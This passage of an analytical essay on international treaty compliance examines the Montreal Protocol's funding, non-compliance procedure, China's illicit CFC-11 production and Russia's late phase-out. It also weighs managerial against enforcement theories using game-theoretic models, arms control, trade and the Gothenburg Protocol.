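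Donors have recently become less generous. For 2024–26 the parties agreed on $965 million, the largest sum so far. The treaty's expert panel then estimated that 2027–29 would require between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. The total is little more than half of the panel's lower estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat describes it as adequate. The large carry-over suggests that the Fund had trouble spending the money it already had, so a lack of money may not have been the only obstacle. Still, if the panel was about right, more countries will be able to argue over the next few years that they missed their targets because they received too little help.

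### Adjustments and amendments

Scientists' estimates of the damage to the ozone layer worsened soon after 1987, and the parties were able to respond quickly because the treaty lets them use an "adjustment" to tighten the limits on a chemical it already covers. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the Article 5 countries and the others. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it, six months after formal notice, without ratification. The parties set the industrial countries' 1996 deadline for phasing out CFCs this way.

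Adding a new chemical requires an "amendment", which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 1992, the parties added hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), milder substitutes for CFCs, by amendment. After that, they could tighten the HCFC limits by adjustment, and in 2007 they moved the developing countries' main phase-out date from 2040 to 2030. HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, needed another amendment, adopted in Kigali in 2016. By the end of October 2025, 169 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment.

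Adjustment removes the wait for ratification, but factories still take as long to convert, and a government may still need to change its own regulations. A quick adjustment could therefore, in principle, cause more breaches through time lags. The parties have mostly avoided this by announcing new limits years ahead. The 2007 decision on HCFCs, for instance, set the first limit for developing countries to take effect in 2013.

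### The non-compliance procedure

The negotiators knew in 1987 that some countries would probably fail to comply. Victor recounts that, late in the talks, the United States proposed an elaborate procedure for handling such cases, and that some Europeans took it for a tactic to clutter the agenda. The negotiators settled for a short article in which they promised to work out a procedure later. A group of lawyers drafted one, the parties adopted an interim version in 1990, and Norway and others pressed for a tougher one.

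The final 1992 version of the procedure was milder than advocates of a strong one had wanted. Some of the governments that helped write it doubted their own ability to comply. Victor adds that the United States had by then become less supportive of a strong procedure, because it did not want to be found in breach over its payments to the Multilateral Fund.

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), any party can start a case by writing to the Secretariat with its concerns about another party and supporting evidence. The Secretariat must send the accused country a copy within two weeks. A party can also report itself, and the Secretariat can raise a case, though Victor found it highly reluctant to do so. Up to the end of 1995, the only formal submissions concerned five former communist countries, including Russia, that expected to miss the 1996 deadline.

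The case then goes to the Implementation Committee, which has ten member countries from different regions. Members serve for two years and can be re-elected once. The Committee meets even when it has no formal submissions, and reviews the Secretariat's list of missing or worrying figures. It can question a country and, with that country's agreement, gather information there, though it apparently has never done so. A country whose case is under discussion takes no part in drafting the recommendation. The Committee can only make recommendations to the annual Meeting of the Parties, which decides.

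UNEP's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* (1991) sets out the possible responses to non-compliance. The UN Environment Programme's legal working group drafted the list, and the parties adopted it in much the same form the next year. The parties can give assistance, such as money, training or help with collecting data. They can also issue a caution or suspend some of a country's rights under the treaty, such as its right to trade in a controlled chemical or to receive money from the Fund.

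### Getting countries to send in their figures

Most of the Committee's work in its first five years concerned missing data. Victor reports that by 1994 baseline figures were overdue from 51 developing countries and only nine others. Some rich countries also had trouble reporting. Luxembourg was one of the nine, and Italy had severe bureaucratic problems compiling its reports.

The Committee invited 16 states that had repeatedly failed to report data to explain why. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned either brought some data or sent it shortly before the meeting. Being asked in person evidently helped, although Victor thinks that the Fund's grants for collecting data mattered more in developing countries. Many of these countries had never counted these chemicals before and needed to learn how.

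In 1994 the parties decided to cut off funding to countries that had received help with their data but still hadn't reported a baseline within a year. When Mauritania kept failing to report its data, the Committee recommended withdrawing its Article 5 status, which would have ended its access to the Fund. Mauritania submitted the data within days.

Mauritania may have been able to report all along and used incapacity as an excuse. But the treaty allows countries to send in estimates, and outside consultants often prepared them, so the threat may have produced a rough figure instead of a careful count. Mauritania is also a single case, and supplying a number is far easier than converting an industry. Victor found that the Committee's direct influence was visible only where countries could comply fairly easily.

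He also noticed that the Committee followed up on missing figures but not on suspicious ones. It had the authority to check whether reported data were true but had never tried, and no party had formally challenged another's numbers.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

Reporting is now close to complete. Of the 198 parties, 170 reported their 2024 figures by the deadline of 30 September 2025, and 194 had done so a month later. By July 2026 only Armenia's were missing, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). The late reporters included Iceland, a wealthy state, and the Comoros, whose delegate apologised for a miscommunication. San Marino accepted the Kigali Amendment in 2020 but almost five years later had still not confirmed that it had a licensing system for HFCs.

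The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first HFC targets. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA 2025), a campaign group, is more worried. It counted 14 countries whose reported consumption was above their baselines, 11 of them by at least 25 percent.

The cases that reached the Committee had quite different causes. Zambia appeared to be more than 20 percent over its HFC limit because its officials had counted refrigerant blends and then counted their ingredients again. The corrected figures were within the limit. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines reported HFC consumption equivalent to 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, against a limit of 25,280. Tourism and demand for cooling were growing fast there. In January 2025 the government cut imports so sharply that repair firms struggled to get refrigerant, and a year later it loosened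 the quota. In November 2025 the parties rejected its proposal to return to compliance by 2035 as too slow, and its revised plan sets a target date of 2027. Incapacity, or perhaps a time lag, explains its non-compliance fairly well.

Israel exceeded its HCFC limit deliberately. In November 2023 its government lifted import limits on the chemicals for military and medical cooling by emergency order, and in 2024 the country used 4.33 weighted tonnes against a limit of 1.60. Israel reported the excess itself, pleaded wartime necessity and was well below its limit in 2025. An open, temporary breach like this does little damage to other parties' trust. The Committee responded by reviewing Israel's plan for staying within the limits.

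The Secretariat told the parties in 2025 that even a marginal excess over a limit counts as a compliance issue. This is stricter than the policing of speed limits, where Chayes and Chayes saw some tolerance. But the consequences are usually mild. A country that is working its way back to compliance normally keeps its funding and standing, but is warned that it could lose them.

North Korea is the exception. The Fund had approved about $23.6 million for the country, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6*. North Korea exceeded the HCFC limits in its own recovery plan in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and did not answer the Committee's requests for an explanation. After three formal cautions, the parties suspended all trade in HCFCs with it in November 2025, the first time they had used the procedure's suspension power.

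North Korea replied that its plan had depended on equipment and technology that never arrived, and later blamed UN Security Council sanctions. The UN agencies that had worked there confirmed that the sanctions had stopped their projects. But North Korea had kept within its limits in 2020 and 2022, while sanctions were also in force, and it could have answered a letter without foreign equipment. The agencies could still have offered advice, but North Korea had not asked for any.

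The suspension may also have little effect, since no country had reported selling HCFCs to North Korea after 2021. In July 2026 the Committee went back to persuasion, asking the Secretariat to find a reliable communication channel and look into holding an online workshop.

### CFC-11 from eastern China

All these cases came to light because a government reported a figure that was too high, or reported none. The most serious known breach of the CFC ban didn't show up in the reports. Production of CFC-11, once used to make insulating foam, should have ended worldwide by 2010, and reported output had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, so some emissions were bound to continue, but they should have declined.

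*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) used air samples from remote stations around the world. The concentration of CFC-11 had been falling steadily for a decade, but after 2012 it fell only about half as fast. Montzka and colleagues calculated from this that yearly emissions had grown by about 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000), or 25 percent. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north.

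In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby and colleagues (2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind sometimes brings air from the Chinese mainland. By modelling where the polluted air had come from, they estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounts for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The rest may also have come from China, or from somewhere else, since large parts of the world had no station close enough to tell. Leaks from old foam could not plausibly explain the increase, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

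In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, confirmed that they used CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper and worked well. China had by then begun to restrict HCFC-141b, the legal substitute, which may have raised its price and made illegal CFC-11 more attractive. One manager told the agency that local environmental officials phoned ahead when city inspectors were coming so that the factory could shut for the day.

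China's environment ministry responded with nationwide inspections in 2018. It visited about 1,200 firms and reported only ten using CFC-11. The amounts it seized were tiny compared with the tens of thousands of tonnes that the treaty's experts thought were being produced each year. But the ministry also put inspectors into plants that make carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and prosecutors brought criminal cases.

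Emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 level (Montzka and colleagues, 2021). Measurements from the same two Asian stations showed a large decline in eastern China.

The limits apply to everything made in a country's territory, so illegal production by private firms put China over its limit whether or not the national government knew. The parties passed resolutions about the unexpected emissions but never declared China in breach. No evidence has emerged that the national government approved the production, from which it had little to gain. The firms broke the law deliberately to save money, and the manager's account suggests that some local officials protected them, although one interview can't establish how common this was.

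Incapacity is only a partial explanation. China had the necessary laws, and the Fund had paid to convert its foam industry. Once the findings became public, the authorities suppressed most of the trade within about two years, so they probably had the means to do it earlier and weren't looking hard enough. Local tolerance and weak supervision fit the evidence best. Small factories went back to a cheaper chemical despite a clear rule and a subsidised conversion, and outside measurement prompted the central government to act.

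A similar discrepancy remains unresolved for HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas that escapes as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22. Measured emissions are well above what countries report. In November 2026 the parties asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily. They also discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on the arrangements for countries that would host them.

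## What happened when Russia could not meet the 1996 ozone deadline?

Unlike the Chinese firms that secretly went back to CFC-11, Russia told the other parties to the Montreal Protocol more than a year in advance that it was likely to miss a deadline. As an industrial country, it had to stop making and using CFCs by 1 January 1996, but it took about five years longer. Supporters of both the managerial and enforcement theories can cite the case as evidence. Russia was open about its difficulties and had very little money, but the other parties also restricted its exports and attached conditions to its aid.

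### Why Russia complied until 1995

The Soviet Union joined the protocol in November 1988 on the same terms as Western industrial countries. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, calls the belief that it could keep up with them a facade. When the parties created the Multilateral Fund for developing countries in 1990, they made no such concession to the Soviet Union. The Russian Federation ratified that year's amendment in January 1992, within a month of the Soviet Union's formal end, which committed it to limit more chemicals and pay into the Fund. Later in 1992, the parties brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996 through an adjustment, which bound Russia automatically.

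For several years Russia stayed within its limits because its industry was collapsing. The World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999) reports that Russia's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals fell from 70,000 tonnes in 1990 to about 48,000 in 1992. The GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009) records that Russian factories made some 3.5 million refrigerators in 1993 and fewer than 1.2 million in 1996. (The GEF is the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that later paid for much of Russia's phase-out.) In August 1995 Russia and six other former communist countries admitted in a joint statement, reproduced by the Ozone Secretariat, that their reductions came largely from falling output rather than safer technology.

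Downs and colleagues would say that Russia's cooperation had almost no depth in these years, since the slump would have cut its CFC use with or without a treaty. That changed when the limit dropped to zero. The surviving factories still relied on CFCs, so the government had to restrict production, pay for expensive imported substitutes or break the treaty.

Even the good record before 1996 is open to some doubt. Victor reports that some observers thought Russia was already breaking the ban on halons, which had applied to industrial countries since 1994. Russia's own figures showed compliance, and the parties accepted them. But the GEF Evaluation Office later listed halons among the chemicals Russia had failed to phase out on time, with 926 weighted tonnes still in use in 1996.

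### How a request became a self-report

Russia first raised the prospect of non-compliance in October 1994, at the parties' annual meeting. In May 1995 it made a statement to a working group of the parties on behalf of itself, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine. The Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, followed with a letter. The five countries wanted a five-year grace period. Victor says they meant to take this request directly to the Meeting of the Parties, where governments would have bargained over it.

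The Implementation Committee took up the matter first. According to the Ozone Secretariat, its meeting on 25 August treated the statement and the letter as a formal submission by countries reporting their own non-compliance. Werksman calls this a bold step, because Russia had not presented the documents that way. But Russia, then a member of the Committee, didn't protest, and its delegates attended and answered questions.

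The Committee relied on a clause for a party that cannot comply "despite its best bona fide efforts". By using it, the Committee gave Russia the benefit of the doubt before examining the evidence. It also gained the right to examine that evidence, which it might not have had if Russia had just asked the other governments for a favour.

The Committee had little evidence to examine at first because Russia, alone among the five, had not reported its data. Its delegate explained that the figures were spread among several agencies, and that imports and exports could only be estimated because there had been no strict border controls within the former Soviet Union until 1995. The Committee considered a new government decree on protecting the ozone layer a first step, but still wanted production figures and a timetable. Russia promised more information by 10 October.

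The Committee met the other countries six days later and found that their problems differed. Poland needed only a small amount of one CFC to service refrigerators, and hoped to buy recycled gas abroad. Bulgaria expected its needs to shrink if it received a grant. The treaty's expert group on the former communist economies thought Poland and Bulgaria might be about two years late, while Russia, Belarus and Ukraine might be about four years late. A five-year grace period for all of them would have given Poland far more time than it needed. The Committee's president, the Austrian diplomat Hugo Schally, also said there was no legal basis for a general exemption.

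### Russia's arguments

Russia argued that the Soviet Union, not the Russian Federation, had ratified the protocol. Werksman points out that this was only partly accurate, because Russia itself had ratified the 1990 amendment. Russia had also inherited most of the factories. By its own account, they had made 110,000 of the 125,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals that the Soviet Union produced in 1990.

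The Russian minister also told the parties that the Soviet collapse was "beyond doubt a case of force majeure", the legal term for an event beyond a state's control that makes it impossible to perform an obligation. Russia combined this argument with a related doctrine, under which a fundamental change of circumstances may release a state from a treaty. Werksman thinks judges and scholars disagree too much for anyone to say whether either argument would have succeeded. The timing was awkward for Russia, however, because the parties had adopted the 1996 deadline by consensus in November 1992, almost a year after the Soviet Union collapsed.

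Russia never tried to use these doctrines to leave or suspend the treaty, and Werksman concludes that it raised them mainly to win sympathy. It could have withdrawn after giving notice, but as a non-party it would have lost the right to sell CFCs to developing countries that belonged to the protocol. It also depended heavily on the goodwill of Western governments, which strongly supported the treaty.

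The argument about fairness was more persuasive. Developing countries had ten extra years and help from the Multilateral Fund, while Russia had neither and was supposed to pay into the Fund. By April 1996 it was more than $54 million behind with its payments. Russia complained that it was now poorer than many of the countries it had to help, and by some measures its income per head was lower than that of Brazil, which could receive money from the Fund. The 1992 conventions on climate change and biodiversity had promised former communist countries some flexibility, and Russia wanted the ozone treaty to do the same.

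Russia undermined this case a little by lobbying at the same time to join the OECD, a group of rich countries. Unfairness is also a better reason to amend a treaty than to break it, and Russia never formally proposed an amendment. But the other governments plainly felt some sympathy. Their technical experts observed that doing nothing might speed up the phase-out by driving Russian firms out of business. They advised against doing nothing because thousands of people would lose their jobs, and because the parties had been more supportive of other countries in difficulty.

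### The Vienna decision

The parties met in Vienna from 5 to 7 December 1995, a few weeks before the deadline, so they could not yet find Russia in breach. In UNEP's *Decision VII/18* they recorded that Russia had complied in 1995 and that they expected it not to comply in 1996. A year later, in UNEP's *Decision VIII/25*, they formally found that Russia had not complied in 1996.

The parties took note that Russia's phase-out would be gradual and recommended that it receive international aid, but they did not extend its deadline. The Committee had noted that nothing in the protocol allowed a later date for an individual party. Werksman observes that the parties thereby conceded a period of non-compliance without setting a new deadline or a precedent for other countries. In practice, Russia got much of the time it had asked for, but because it remained in breach, it had to keep explaining itself,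 unlike a developing country in its grace period.

Exports were the most contentious part of the decision. Russia supplied CFCs to much of the former Soviet Union and wanted to sell them to developing countries, which could legally keep buying them for years. Some developing countries also made CFCs and pressed for limits that would have shut Russia out of this market. The Committee and the Russian delegation had already failed to agree on trade.

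The parties settled on ambiguous wording. They allowed Russia to export the chemicals to industrial-country parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the association of former Soviet republics, provided that the buyers did not resell them. This implied a ban on sales to other industrial countries, but the parties did not state one explicitly, and they said nothing about direct sales to developing countries. Werksman doubts whether they imposed any ban at all.

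Russia resolved the ambiguity partly in its own favour. From July 1996 it exported only to the CIS and to developing countries, according to UNEP's *Decision IX/31*, and so kept the market that its competitors had wanted to close. It did this openly, and the parties recorded it without complaint. Russia's conduct was much closer to a good-faith reading than to what happened at Krasnoyarsk.

Russia had nonetheless objected strongly in Vienna. It argued that the parties should go through their list of possible measures in order, first giving aid, then issuing cautions, and only then restricting trade. Werksman adds that Russia could also have objected that the parties were restricting its trade before finding it in breach, and were holding it responsible for what buyers did in other countries.

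Russia demanded a vote on the decision but was refused. The Secretariat said that, by the parties' usual practice, a decision passed by consensus if only one party objected, and the report would record that party's position. Werksman calls this "consensus minus one". The parties had overridden a lone objector only once before, when Japan had a technical reservation about the legal status of the Multilateral Fund, and never when the objector's own conduct was in question. If Russia had been able to block the decision, the Committee would have had little beyond persuasion to use against it.

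### Aid in instalments

Russia could not draw on the Multilateral Fund because it did not count as a developing country. The GEF, which finances environmental projects through the World Bank and two UN agencies, provided funding instead. It says it opened an ozone programme in 1995 for former communist countries in this position. To qualify, a country had to have ratified the 1990 amendment and either be complying with the protocol or show clearly how it would begin to. The GEF largely left the Implementation Committee to judge whether a country's plan was good enough.

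This arrangement gave the Committee more influence than its formal powers did. Victor says that the five countries did not report themselves entirely voluntarily, because the GEF wanted the Committee and the parties to approve the plans of Russia, Belarus and Ukraine before it paid for more projects there. He notes that Russia handed over its full baseline figures only when the Committee would not approve its plan without them. In the Vienna decision, the parties added that if Russia's reports or actions were disputed, payments should wait until Russia had settled the dispute with the Committee.

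The GEF approved a grant of up to $60 million in April 1996 and divided it into three tranches. Its governing council approved the second tranche on condition that Russia first gave satisfactory answers to a list of the Committee's questions. Developing countries worried that the former communist countries would use up the GEF's money while failing to pay what they owed to the Multilateral Fund, and the council suspended new ozone projects while it reconsidered who was eligible. The GEF eventually spent $56.6 million on Russia's phase-out, not much more than Russia had owed the Fund in 1996.

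The first factory to convert was Arnest, one of Russia's largest makers of aerosol cans. It had used about 2,456 tonnes of CFCs a year as propellant, the gas that forces the product out of the can. The GEF paid $5.65 million of the $15.8 million cost of switching to hydrocarbons. These are cheap but flammable, so the factory needed new filling lines, storage tanks and fire protection. By mid-1998 it had stopped using CFCs and replaced its old filling lines. In January 1999 Russian officials checked that the critical equipment had been destroyed.

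Some of the other spending was less careful. The GEF Evaluation Office found that planners had based the grants for two aerosol companies on a capacity of 20 million cans a year, although the companies had made only 4.3 million and 6 million in 1996. At one site the money also paid for new buildings and road paving. The treaty's funding rules do not cover general upgrading of this kind.

### The late phase-out

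The parties measure these chemicals in ODP tonnes, which are tonnes multiplied by a chemical's ozone-depletion potential. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as one ODP tonne, and a tonne of halon 1301 counts as ten. Russia's consumption of CFCs fell from 20,990 ODP tonnes in 1995 to 12,345 in 1996, according to UNEP's *Decision X/26*. With halons and the other banned chemicals, the 1996 total was 13,955. The limit was zero except for essential uses that the parties had exempted, and none of Russia's consumption qualified.

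Russia did better than its phase-out plan, but the plan was generous. It allowed Russian factories to produce 28,000 ODP tonnes of CFCs in 1996, and they made 16,770. The World Bank reports that by 1998 total production was down to about 12,000 tonnes and consumption was under 10,000.

In 1998 the parties became stricter. They recorded Russia's promises to cut its CFC consumption to 6,280 ODP tonnes in 1999 and to end it by 1 June 2000. As long as Russia kept these commitments, they would treat it like a party in good standing, and it should continue to receive aid. They also formally cautioned Russia that if it failed to do so, they would consider trade measures to cut off the supply of CFCs and halons.

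The remaining difficulty was the factories that made the chemicals. The environmental news service edie reported that Russia accounted for only about 9 percent of world production but had almost half of world capacity. If demand recovered, the idle plants could start up again. In October 1998 the World Bank and a group of donors agreed on a plan to pay the producers to close permanently, with $19 million from the donors and a proposed $8.5 million from the GEF.

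The donors would release 30 percent of the money once all the producers had signed agreements, and the other 70 percent only after independent inspectors had confirmed that every plant had permanently closed. A single factory that stayed open could therefore have cost the others most of their payments.

Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, but not by long. According to UNEP's *Decision XIII/17*, it stopped importing and exporting the chemicals in March 2000 and ended its CFC production on 20 December, about six months later than promised. The parties did not impose the trade measures they had threatened. In UNEP's *Decision XIV/35* of 2002, they accepted that Russia's figures for 2001 confirmed a complete phase-out, and commended its efforts. Russia thus returned to compliance about five years after the original deadline, close to the extension it had requested but never formally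 received.

Calling the phase-out "complete" was a slight exaggeration. The GEF Evaluation Office found that some use of carbon tetrachloride continued after the target date and appears to have ended only by 2003. In 2009 Russia was still making and using CFCs for medical aerosols and in its aerospace industry, but under exemptions that the parties approved each year.

The whole phase-out cost roughly $100 million. The GEF paid $56.6 million, other donors $19 million, and Russian companies about $24 million. About $3 million of the money for closing factories was still unspent in 2009.

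### Smuggling and doubtful figures

CFCs were cheap in Russia and increasingly scarce in the West, so smuggling them was profitable. Werksman cites an estimate by the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 were as large as the amount the EU could legally make that year. Victor describes Russian export controls as lax. Neither claims that the Russian government organised the trade. But Russia was supposedly complying in 1994, which suggests that its good standing revealed little about what private traders were doing.

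Smuggling could make Russia's record look worse or better, depending on whether factories had reported the smuggled chemicals. If a factory reported a tonne of CFCs and somebody then smuggled it abroad, nobody would record the export, so the tonne would still count as Russian consumption and the country's record would look worse than it was. If the factory never reported the tonne, the record would look better. Victor found that many observers privately distrusted the Russian data but had no independent way to check them.

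Closing the factories removed much of this uncertainty, since inspectors can confirm that a plant has shut more easily than they can trace its past sales. The closures were also supposed to cut off the smugglers' supply, and the GEF Evaluation Office reports that they probably reduced illegal trade worldwide at the time. In 2009 Russian firms told the evaluators that CFCs were still easy to buy locally, but the labels suggested they came from China.

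### Help or pressure?

On the managerial reading, Russia was an honest party in serious trouble. It gave early warning, stayed in the treaty and submitted a plan, and the other parties helped it comply instead of punishing it. They were patient when it missed later targets, and it closed its factories within months.

"Incapacity" is the weak point in this reading, because Chayes and Chayes themselves say it seldom fits a duty to refrain from something. Russia could have banned CFC production by decree in 1996, but it lacked the means to do so without bankrupting factories and leaving people without working refrigerators. The experts also noted that Russia had an interest in continuing to make CFCs, because it had no domestic industry for the substitutes. Its government was partly unable to comply and partly unwilling to accept the harm that complying would cause, and most of the other parties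 evidently thought it unreasonable to expect Russia to accept that harm.

According to the enforcement reading, Russia acted when it had something to lose. The best evidence is that Russia supplied its baseline data once approval of its plan depended on them. The closure payments also fit this reading, since producers would receive most of the money only after shutting down. There is less evidence that the trade restrictions had much effect. They left Russia free to sell to its neighbours and to developing countries. Limiting exports also does not by itself lower a country's consumption under the treaty's formula, because a tonne that is produced but not exported counts as consumed.

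Nor did Russia have much reason to fear tougher trade measures. By the GEF Evaluation Office's count, the parties took 38 decisions about 15 former communist countries, and many of those decisions mentioned possible sanctions. Many of the countries were late, and the parties never imposed any. (The evaluators evidently did not count the export limits of 1995, which Victor thought might amount to the first substantial trade sanctions under the protocol.)

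Much of the decline in Russia's CFC use had little to do with help or pressure. Consumption fell by 41 percent between 1995 and 1996, but Russia and the World Bank signed their grant agreement only at the end of September 1996, so no factory had converted with GEF money by then. By May 1999 the GEF project had eliminated about 2,500 tonnes of annual use. The World Bank attributed most of the fall since 1992 to the decline of industry and the failure of weaker firms.

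Foreign money probably did more to make the decline last than to cause it. The World Bank's cost estimates imply that Russian plants could still have made around 100,000 tonnes of CFCs a year or more, many times their 1998 output. By paying to close the plants, the donors made it much harder for CFC production to return when the economy recovered.

It is harder to say whether the conditions on that money mattered as much as the money itself. Supporters of the managerial theory would call the grants assistance, while supporters of the enforcement theory would point out that withholding a grant works much like a penalty. Separating the two effects would require a similar country that received the same help without conditions, but the GEF attached conditions to all its ozone grants in the region.

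## Do ambiguity, incapacity and time lags explain non-compliance when tested?

Comparisons across many states and treaties might show how often ambiguity, incapacity or time lags cause breaches, which one country's history can't. Most of the useful comparisons come from Europe, where pollution treaties give each country its own numerical limit and the EU keeps records of its members' breaches. They support the managerial theory less than its proponents might have hoped. They also share a difficulty that Downs and colleagues raised in 1996, which is that states choose the treaties they sign.

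### The school orchestra

Downs and colleagues explain the problem with a story. A school board member wants to know whether cutting the music budget has done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in a rival district that has kept its funding, and counts the mistakes. Both districts' orchestras make very few, although hers have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that her orchestras may have switched to easier music.

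Governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so compliance would probably be high whether or not penalties mattered. A researcher therefore needs to know how difficult each treaty was to comply with, which Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation. They suggest estimating it by comparing the treaty's limit with the situation when states signed, or with the trend at the time, though they admit that both estimates are crude.

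Simmons (2010), in *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, finds a similar problem in almost all research on whether treaties change behaviour. States that ratify a treaty differ from states that don't, and those differences may explain their later conduct better than the treaty does. She considers the statistical methods for dealing with this highly imperfect.

### A model of tariff cuts

To show why deeper treaties need stronger penalties, Downs and colleagues imagine two states that tax each other's goods. Each wants the other's tariff low but prefers some protection for its own industries. Without a treaty, both charge 100 percent. A treaty commits them to equal cuts. In each period, a state can keep to the treaty or raise its tariff to whatever level suits it best. If one cheats, both go back to high tariffs for a set number of periods.

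A small tariff cut is easy to sustain. At 100 percent, each state is charging the tariff it prefers, given the other's tariff, so it loses very little by lowering it slightly and benefits immediately from the other state's cut. As the cuts get deeper, each state moves further from the tariff it would choose for itself, and the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty.

In their example, two periods of punishment are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and 37.19 percent is the deepest cut that even endless punishment can support.

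The threat of losing a treaty deters cheating only up to a point, because the cheating state gains now and suffers later. Downs and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, so a benefit one period away is worth 95 percent as much as the same benefit today, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent. Losing one unit in every future period is then equivalent to losing 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + ... = 19 units today. If cheating once brings in more than 19 times what the treaty is worth per period, a state will cheat even though it loses the treaty forever.

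The 37.19 percent figure is illustrative, because it depends on the payoffs that Downs and colleagues chose for their example. More patient governments could sustain deeper cuts. With a discount factor of 0.99, future losses would add up to 99 units instead of 19.

The model also assumes that each state would keep some tariff even if the other had none, and that the two react to each other moderately enough for tariff wars to settle down. For the managerial theory, the more important assumptions are that both states know exactly what the treaty requires and can set their tariffs as they please. These assumptions rule out ambiguity, incapacity and time lags, so the model can't show how often they cause breaches. It does show that deeper cooperation needs larger penalties where states are tempted to cheat. Downs and colleagues accept that their argument "fizzles" if such temptation is rare.

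### Are most treaties shallow?

Their first evidence that it isn't rare comes from arms control. When SALT I froze land-based missile launchers, the United States wasn't building any new ones. SALT II allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Neither treaty required much sacrifice, so we can learn little from good compliance with them.

START is harder for Downs and colleagues to explain, because it cut missiles and bombers by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent without providing for penalties. They reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened without the treaty. They point out that nobody would judge NATO's depth by comparing Germany's conduct during the Second World War with its conduct afterwards. This is reasonable, but a critic could use the same argument to dismiss almost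 any deep treaty as shallow, because judging depth always requires a guess about what states would have done without the treaty.

They also consider the Montreal Protocol shallow, citing work by the economists Scott Barrett, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who concluded that it mostly wrote down cuts in CFCs that countries were willing to make anyway. That may be true of the original promise to halve CFC use, but the later phase-out demanded much more, and the Chinese foam makers who went back to CFC-11 plainly had something to gain by cheating. The protocol doesn't clearly support the managerial side either, because it threatened countries that didn't join with trade restrictions from the start.

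Downs and colleagues expect managerial theorists to answer that arms control is a special case, and that states cooperate more over trade and the environment. They are sympathetic to this reply but think the history of trade counts against it. Under the GATT, a government could block a ruling against itself, and the members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to more demanding rules and created the World Trade Organization in 1995, they also removed that veto. Rulings and permission to retaliate now took effect automatically unless every member objected. The rules and the penalties became stricter together, as the model predicts.

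Breaches of the GATT are also hard to blame on misunderstanding. The European Community subsidised its oilseed producers, the United States restricted sugar imports, and Japan limited imports of beef and citrus fruit. Downs and colleagues accept that some of the rules were ambiguous, but they think the main cause was pressure from domestic producers, whose support politicians valued. They suspect that governments keep trade penalties fairly low so that they won't be punished heavily when they break the rules themselves to satisfy an important industry. If so, mild penalties are weak evidence that governments regard breaches as accidents.

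Incapacity is a more plausible explanation for non-compliance in fishing, because monitoring catches is expensive. But the worst offenders were often developed countries that could have paid for it. Their governments saw little point in restraining their own fleets while others ignored the limits.

The oil tanker rules that Chayes and Chayes cite as a success for better rule design also involved a penalty. Port officials could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new tanks that the rules required made breaches easy to see, and detention made them expensive, so it is difficult to say how well either would have worked alone.

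Downs and colleagues chose prominent cases to show that self-interested breaches happen, and the cases do show that. They don't claim that these cases are typical. Estimating how much of all non-compliance comes from ambiguity, incapacity or time lags requires a sample that wasn't selected for self-interested breaches.

### The Gothenburg Protocol

The most direct test uses the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, a European treaty on air pollution. It set ceilings on each party's emissions of sulphur, nitrogen oxides (NOx), ammonia and volatile organic compounds, to be met by 2010. NOx, which comes largely from burning fuel, contributes to acid rain and smog. The treaty had no penalties for missing a ceiling.

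The political scientist Andreas Kokkvoll Tveit examined one country's failure closely (Tveit, in *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?*). In a companion article, he tested ambiguity, incapacity and time lags across the protocol's parties. Each observation was one country's target for one pollutant, which he compared with the emissions the country had reported by 2015. He recorded whether the country met the target and by how much it missed or beat it.

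To test for ambiguity, Tveit read the treaty closely and looked for disputes about its meaning. The ceilings are amounts in tonnes that apply from a set date. Germany's NOx ceiling, for example, is 1,081 thousand tonnes from 2010, according to the country's environment agency. Tveit found no disagreement over the ceilings, so ambiguity explained none of the breaches.

Tveit measured capacity mainly by income per head and the World Bank's index of government effectiveness, which draws on surveys of experts, citizens and businesses. He also tried the Bank's index of regulatory quality. None of these measures was associated with better compliance. Every party met its sulphur target, so the failures all involved the other three pollutants. When he accounted for differences between pollutants, more capable states had significantly worse compliance.

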